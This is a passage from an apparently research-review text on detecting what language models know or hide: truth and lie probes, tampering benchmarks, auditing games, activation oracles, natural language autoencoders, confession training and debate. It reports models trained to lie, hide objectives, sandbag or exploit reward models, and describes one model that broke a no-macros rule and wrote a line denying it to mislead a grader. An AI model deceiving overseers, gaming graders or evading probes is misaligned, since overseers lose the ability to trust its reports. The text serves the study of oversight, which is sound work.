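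A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and how well a probe works also depends on which layer it reads. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. A developer couldn't test every layer on Bob's hard questions, because that would require the missing labels, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question used for training. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to avoid very early layers too. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts classified negated facts almost exactly backwards in those layers, but classified them well in the middle layers.

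Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's mistakes as anomalies, without using any examples of them. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's outputs were from the usual pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, and almost perfectly where the model had learned Bob's mistakes well. But all of Bob's prompts contain his name and none of Alice's do, so the test can't show whether the detector would flag a false answer without such a change in the prompt.

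Several checks support the main result but also narrow it. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts did almost as well as one trained on Alice's prompts, so the models still represented the truth while answering falsely. However, some probes with random weights also did reasonably well once the experimenters had chosen which end of the scale meant "true", so a fairly good score is weak evidence that a model has one special feature for truth. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%, although the best method fell only from 87% to 83%.

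### The SmartVault in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each carry out some commands, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. In one program, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that the shine and description measurements always look right. The robber then removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements indicate a diamond that is no longer there.

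The detector has to tell cases like this from cases where the measurements look good because the diamond is safe. Its training data include 5,000 *trusted* programs, built from 29 simple command templates that can't make the measurements misleading, so the measurements show whether the diamond is safe. Another 20,000 *untrusted* programs can also use 76 templates that are more complicated. For these, the detector gets the measurements but isn't told whether the diamond is safe, and in 10% of them the measurements all look good although the diamond is gone.

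Roger and colleagues started from a model trained to predict the measurements, much like ARC's predictor. They compared several ways to turn it into a detector:

- Train a probe, or the whole model, on the trusted programs and apply it to the untrusted ones. This is the strategy ARC rejected first.
- Train a probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, perhaps because an attempt at tampering fooled only two of the three. Then distrust any program that resembles these, even if all its measurements look good.
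- Train a probe to tell trusted programs with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements, on the theory that successful tampering will look least like the trusted cases.
- Remove from the activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements are good, then train a probe on the trusted programs.
- Retrain the model to predict whether all the measurements are good, but leave out untrusted programs where they aren't. The model then has less reason to use signs of tampering in its prediction.

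Each detector was scored by how often it rates a safe diamond above a stolen one when all the measurements look good. A human simulator that relied only on the measurements would score 0.5. For comparison, another detector was trained on the true labels of untrusted cases. There are also three other datasets with the same structure.

| Dataset | What can look good misleadingly | How the methods compared |
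|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best method was far from perfect; true labels gave almost perfect detection |
| Edited texts | Three signs that a condition triggered an edit | The best method beat the baselines but didn't come close to true labels |
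| Computer programs | Test cases | No method made significant progress towards the score with true labels |

According to the paper's results section, none of the methods came close to the results with true labels on the diamond task, but according to its summary table, four did. On the stories, a probe trained on the trusted cases had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones. This is worse than believing the measurements, and it shows that a probe can fail without being a human simulator.

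The method that looks for disagreeing measurements did best on the stories and the edited texts. It learns from tampering that partly failed, so it may help less against a planner skilled enough to avoid such failures. It also uses the untrusted cases themselves, which ARC's first strategy doesn't. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the poor results on computer programs came from the methods or from the artificial data. The program dataset includes no strong traces of failed tampering, and the model predicted even the measurements poorly.

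### Probes for lies

Most later work addresses the narrower question of whether a model believes its own statement is false. The best-known example is a 2025 probe from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the probe is trained on true scientific statements, each placed after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The probe learns which instruction came before each statement.

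Apollo reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, and said its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2%. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, then in 100,000 replies this probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms, roughly 14 for every lie it caught.

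#### Other kinds of lie

A monitor will encounter lies its training data didn't include. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question for the one a supposed expert prefers.

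Sycophancy is the lie that most resembles ARC's fear, since the model gives the answer a person already believes. A score near chance shows only that the probes didn't track the truth reliably, not that they had learned to track the person's belief. Chat training seems to make this worse. On this test, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 in the pretrained model and 0.62 in the chat version. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on every kind of truth and lie, it did well on all of them, so the activations did contain a usable signal. But finding it took labelled examples of the lies that the other probes had missed.

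*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found larger failures in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on instructions to answer factual questions honestly or falsely had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new examples of the same kind. But the probe for the largest model scored 0.147 when tested on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs, so it mostly ranked lies as more honest than the truth.

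Some failures are easier to repair. When Kumar made the largest model talk in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, a probe trained on ordinary replies did no better than chance. Adding examples in four of the styles to the probe's training data raised its average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. More varied training data can help, but Kumar knew which kind of variation to add.

*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies from open models, includes several kinds of lie that existing detectors consistently missed, especially when the transcript alone wasn't enough to identify the lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used this collection to study what an outside auditor needs to detect lies by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The study varied the number of examples, the size of the probe and its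 access to the model, from the text alone to many layers of activations. Access to at least one layer was crucial. On kinds of lie missing from the probe's training data, a larger probe helped, but access to more layers didn't always help.

#### Larger models and trained lies

Lie detectors often work better on more capable models, at least when experimenters tell the models to lie. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters detected deceptive arguments no better than chance. The probes' accuracy was 70–80% on models above 7 billion parameters and over 90% on versions trained to reason at length. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on the more capable ones.

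They then trained models to lie, producing 13 model organisms. One of these assumes that the user is a woman and chooses French word endings accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. On the original models, the detectors had a typical *balanced accuracy* (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81–0.85 for prompted lies. On the organisms, Apollo's probe and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities fell to about 0.5, which is chance. A new probe, applied after the model is asked "Did you lie?", scored 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but this comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

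This part of the literature barely addresses the difference between easy and hard cases. The models know the answers, people can check them, and training and testing differ mainly in why the model lies. Good results would be encouraging for ELK, but would not show that the same probe works on facts nobody can check.

### What is the probe reading?

A probe can score well by detecting something that correlates with truth in the training data, but it will then fail on cases where that correlation doesn't hold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

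With an ally, the truth and the answer the game rewards are identical. A probe trained only on allies gets exactly the same labels whether the experimenter means it to read one or the other. With a rival, the two are opposites, so any score from this probe satisfies

AUROC for the rewarded answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival. At its last layer, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the rewarded answer. The model still represented the truth, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, and could have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. But the experiment shows that a probe with perfect training labels can get almost every new case wrong.

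The first probe didn't always fail like this. At earlier layers of the same model it recovered the truth perfectly, in line with the results for Alice and Bob. It also scored well above chance on two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer. When the labels are equal, then, a probe can succeed or fail, as ARC argued, and other features of the model determine which happens.

#### Controls for correlates

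Experimenters can test whether a probe relies on a particular correlate of truth by building cases in which the two conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues did this to explain why so many lie detectors missed false statements by role-played characters. In the first version of their test, true answers came from a normal assistant and false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the difference in instructions. They then placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character.

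In another test, they compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, they asked the model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives some of the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
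| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo's probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus orders to give wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's probe and the "Did you lie?" probe did well until true and false answers followed the same instruction. The first probe in the table kept its score under that condition but failed the obedience test badly, so failing a control doesn't always mean failing at the original task. Passing every control isn't enough either. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two others almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more correlates to find. Their new probe did well partly because they had trained it on orders to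 give wrong answers, which break the link between truth and obedience.

Kumar checked whether probes detect lies or just the instruction to lie. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction. The probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.998 on these and 1.000 on the real lies, as one would expect if it were detecting the instruction. The probe could also be detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word, which may be greater when the model lies. But removing the effect of this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty can't explain the result.

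Another control is to alter the feature a probe found and see whether the model's answers change. This comes closer to testing ARC's requirement that the model use the fact as well as represent it. The results are discouraging for the probes that generalise best. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made a model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the most general direction made it slightly worse. In one of Jayabahu's models, the probe that read the truth better also had less influence on the answers. These probes may read information that the model holds but barely uses.

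### Has the human simulator appeared?

None of these experiments has identified a probe that predicts what a human evaluator would believe. In several of them, however, a probe could track something similar, such as a character's belief or the output of a misleading measurement.

| Source | What the probe could follow instead of the truth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Bob's answers | Rare in middle layers, sometimes in later ones |
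| Roger and colleagues | Measurements that look good | Results varied; on the stories, probes trained on trusted cases did worse than following them would |
| Ying and colleagues | The belief of a user the model wants to please | Near chance, which doesn't show what the probes followed |
| Jayabahu | The answer the game rewards | Almost complete at the last layer of models that reliably lied to rivals |
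| von Klinski and colleagues | A character's private false belief | Most probes followed the truth at least somewhat better |

The last row comes closest to ARC's human simulator. Von Klinski and colleagues told the model to play someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.62 and 1.000 for the truth. The exception scored 0.000, but its developers had reversed its scale because this worked better in their tests. So the probes mostly didn't track the character's belief when the model had no instruction to express it. They were much more likely to track what the model was about to say or its instructions.

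This is some evidence that training simple probes on today's models doesn't usually produce a human simulator. It is weaker evidence about ARC's reporter, which could be a large network able to compute people's beliefs itself. A linear probe can't do that, so if the model doesn't already compute what an evaluator would believe, the probe can't become a human simulator, however ambiguous its labels are.

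The hard questions were also not hard in ARC's sense, because anyone with a calculator can check Bob's sums, and the experimenters wrote the rules for his mistakes. All the questions use ordinary human concepts, so none of the tests could reveal a failure caused by ontology mismatch.

Mallen and colleagues point out another possible failure that their design excludes. Their models used correct knowledge for Alice and a false rule for Bob, so the training prompts gave the probe honest cases to learn from. A model might instead use a single process that always aims at something other than truth but gives correct answers wherever people can check them. The probe would then have no honest cases to learn from, even though every training label was correct.

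Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so their tests included nothing that searched for ways to fool the detector, as the vault's planner would. Kumar cites experiments in which training a model against a probe reduced the probe's score to chance level while the model continued to deceive.

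## Can researchers uncover what a model was trained to hide?

A probe looks for one property that somebody chose in advance, so it doesn't help much when nobody knows what a model is hiding. Researchers study this situation with *auditing games*. One team trains a model to have a secret and not reveal it. Other people, or AI agents, then get the model and some tools and try to find the secret. The first team knows the secret, so it can tell whether the others succeed.

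### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- *Taboo* gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in its prompt or its training data.
- *Secret Side Constraint* receives an extra instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. It obeys the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.
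- *User Gender* gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers also checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, a Taboo model should keep hinting at its secret word even when it is free to choose any word. On tests like this, the trained models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt.

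A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and was given one exchange with the model hiding the secret, along with the output of one tool. It could then make one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction.

Some of the tools were *black-box* methods, which use only the model's input and output text. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a related method, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may have learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

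*White-box* methods use the model's activations. The *logit lens* takes the activations from a middle layer and shows which words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there. Sparse autoencoders identify which recognisable features are active. "Fuzzing" adds random noise to the activations to try to disrupt whatever keeps the secret hidden.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's message uncovered the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in these two settings, but less. Hardly anything worked on Taboo, because its training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. Prefilling did notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

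Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The white-box methods helped in most settings on ordinary requests, where the model needs the secret to reply. The vault's predictor is more like a model answering ordinary requests, since ARC is concerned with facts that the predictor uses in its forecast.

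### Audits of hidden objectives

In 2025 Anthropic built a harder auditing game around a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score replies during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditors had to work out that a single objective, pleasing reward models, was behind dozens of odd habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

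People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, another Anthropic project, therefore replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick with its first hypothesis. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

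Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, half with an explicit penalty for confessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

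| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper made such a difference partly because the agent used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. Pushing the activations towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those faults. The agent also missed good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such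 problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. The hardest models had been trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. The agent found only 22.2% of their secrets on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models penalised for confessing.

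Audits do better when the model hasn't been trained to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal the sabotage. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

### Activation oracles

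An auditor would find activations much easier to use if she could ask questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions. The method works like this:

1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one or more points in the text.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
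3. While the oracle processes the prompt, add each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder, according to *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖. This gives *v* the same length as *h*, so that it neither overwhelms the oracle's activation nor disappears in it.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about hidden instructions given to the target, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about texts with known labels, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the recorded activations. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

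None of these examples comes from a model trained to keep a secret. Even so, the oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people. They gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for the person's favourite food, among other things. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The scores may be low because the facts were only faintly present in the activations. The open models answered over 80% of direct questions correctly but were close to chance when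 the same questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions.

The test used facts missing from the prompt because an oracle can otherwise score well by *text inversion*, reconstructing the text the target model was reading and answering from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

An oracle also answers when it has little information, because its training doesn't teach it to express doubt. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Their minimal training recipe probably made such errors more common.

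### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest an answer to the oracle. The natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the target model to describe activations in text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text.

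1. Show Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and have it guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each.
2. Train the writer to produce these guesses from the target's activations, and the rebuilder to produce the activations from the guesses.
3. Stop using the guesses. For each new activation, let the writer produce several descriptions, and reward it for those from which the rebuilder gets closest to the original.
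4. At the same time, train the rebuilder to reduce its error on the writer's descriptions.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations)/(variance of the original activations).

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It is about 0.3–0.4 after the second step and reaches 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

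#### How researchers check the descriptions

The reward in the third step doesn't depend on whether a description is true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the rebuilder was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

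The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behavior. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, used the rebuilder to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

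That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain this way. A user asked for an odd number, while a hidden instruction promised a reward for even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

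The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and then seek confirmation by other methods. These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors mainly want to know what the model is thinking, and the error rate for claims about that is unknown.

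#### Use on Claude

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, partly to check whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. In each transcript, the researchers took 50 random points in the model's replies and had another model check whether any of the tool's descriptions mentioned a test. They found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never voiced any suspicion.

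Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they pushed the activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. On a test involving blackmail, the measure showed less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because the 50 randomly chosen points often missed the relevant passage.

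The tool also exposed a trick during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that run a set of commands), but it used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. The descriptions portrayed this line as a way to mislead the task's grader, although the model wrote nothing about a grader.

Anthropic reports that in the game with the hidden objective, an auditing agent with the tool won 12–15% of the time without seeing the model's training data. Without the tool, the agent won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier agents had won with a sparse autoencoder only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents about reward models.

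The comparison with the other tools isn't entirely fair, because the writer starts as a copy of the model under investigation and has already learned from the invented documents. It might recognise signs of the model's odd habits and fill in the rest from memory, and some of its descriptions named the fictional study. The information would still be useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the objective was present in the activations. A writer trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, which suggests that the activations played some part.

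### Training models to admit faults

It would be simpler if models confessed when asked, and Wang and colleagues tried to get Claude models to do so in five situations in which they lie. Two of these use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. In one, its instructions pressure it to lie about a fact, and in the other it answers wrongly because the user seems to want to do harm. The other three situations use models that researchers trained to be dishonest. One does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password, one secretly obeys encoded instructions, and the third has the hidden objective about reward models.

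Wang and colleagues didn't allow any training on labelled examples from these situations, in order to imitate cases that people can't check. Their best training data consisted of confessions on unrelated subjects. In one example, a car-repair assistant with orders to play down serious faults admits, when asked, that its instructions are deceptive. In a second version, it tells a driver with grinding brakes that the car is safe, then admits that this was a lie.

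| Method | Average honesty rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Training on confessions | 52% |
| The same training, plus a prompt describing an "honest-only" mode | 65% |

Training on unrelated data such as code helped much less, so the improvement didn't come merely from the models losing their earlier training to lie. With the training and the prompt together, honesty was near or above 80% in three of the situations. The hidden objective remained the hardest to elicit. On that model, honesty was 36% after training on confessions, compared with 10% with prompting alone.

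Detecting lies was harder to improve. When the researchers quoted a model's replies back to it and asked whether they contained falsehoods, its answers had an average AUROC of 0.82. This rose to 0.88 when the version of the model trained on confessions was the judge. Linear probes and adding noise to the activations did worse than these simple methods.

A model that readily confesses can also make false confessions. When the password model wrote the user's next message, it called the assistant's solution wrong for 77% of incorrect solutions and 40% of correct ones. The training examples also cover only cases where the person writing them knows the truth. A model could learn to admit whatever its evaluator would regard as a fault, which is the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues' theorem describes.

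### Is a planted secret like ordinary knowledge?

It isn't always clear that these models believe what they supposedly hide. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to give the answer by reflex. They surveyed seven families of trained model organisms and found limited evidence of the hidden beliefs in most of them, because the creators had usually checked only the behaviour.

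Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find in activations. In an early version of the secret-keeping experiments, the training data for Taboo and User Gender contained only material related to the secret. This shifted the models' activations towards the secret, and white-box methods did unrealistically well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated chat, but they still warn that a secret that emerges over many stages of training might be spread more widely through a model and be harder to find.

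Some models that were not built for experiments also hide information. Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to contain knowledge that their usual answers don't reveal. Researchers still need another source for the truth to recognise the false answers.

In the most encouraging example, natural language autoencoders helped researchers discover a fact about a model that nobody had planted and that they could then confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders produced repeated references to Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found training examples in which somebody had translated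 the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

Even this discovery was about something people can easily describe and check once they think of it. The planted secrets are similar, since someone had to be able to state them to train them in. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on a model whose concepts don't match human ones. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that 30% could include information that is hard to describe in English.

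### Do the explainers translate?

An activation oracle could learn either of two strategies, much like ARC's direct translator and human simulator. It could interpret the target's activations, or it could reconstruct the prompt from them and say what a reader would conclude. Either strategy could score well in training, because a person who could read the whole prompt could answer most of the training questions. The tests with Taboo and the invented people help to distinguish the strategies, because the answer isn't in the text. The oracles' modest success on those tests suggests that they do some translation. The encoded instruction is a weaker test, because it appears in the prompt and the original Llama model can already decode some Base64. An oracle built from that model might reconstruct the instruction and decode it without using anything the target had inferred.

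The final stage of training a natural language autoencoder doesn't reward pleasing a human evaluator. But the writer begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, which are based only on the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much these guesses matter by training the tool on Qwen2.5-7B with different starting material. When every starting description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, later training removed the sentence within 100 steps because it took up space without helping the rebuilder.

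False descriptions were much harder to remove. In another version, Claude wrote nonsense related to the text instead of sensible guesses. After training, the two tools rebuilt the activations almost equally well, but neither produced many true claims:

| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start of the final stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
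| Deliberate nonsense | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

One possible reason is that even the nonsense usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A tool given only the part of the description about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have followed patterns that the rebuilder learned to decode. The experiment used a small model and little data, and Opus 4.6's autoencoder makes far more accurate claims even though its FVE is only 0.61. This difference is a reason not to treat good reconstruction as a sign of truth.

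ARC's objection to rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI applies here too. A description of the vault could let the rebuilder recover most of the predictor's activations and still be wrong about the diamond.

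## Does debate bring out what models know?

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This gives the judge some help, whereas an auditor has to work out alone what a model is hiding. Researchers have studied debate with both theorems and experiments, so it allows a direct comparison of the two approaches.

### The game

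Paul Christiano helped to propose debate three years before the ELK report. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game that works like this:

1. Two models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

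After training, a developer can simply ask for an answer without holding a debate.

For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so she doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

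The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to be honest. Irving and colleagues regard whether the claim holds in each setting as an empirical question.

They also prove a theorem about how much a weak judge could learn. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one model gives the judge a solution to check, the judge can settle the questions in the class NP, those whose answers are easy to verify. If two models debate perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

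Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one primality test instead of a million tests.

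The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error, which can be as hard as counting the primes himself.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and new rules stopped most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning helped its case. With AI debaters, the opponent could ask a saved copy of the debater, which hadn't seen the rest of the debate, what the statement meant. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate.

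Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of a thousand steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong, so for her each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the flaw. If she challenges one step, it will almost certainly be sound. Checking 50 steps at random would find the flaw only 5% of the time. The judge would have trouble telling this debate from one in which all thousand steps are correct and a dishonest opponent claims that there must be a mistake somewhere.

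Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is wrong, but only someone who knows whether *A* is true can tell which. The debater can split each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is wrong.

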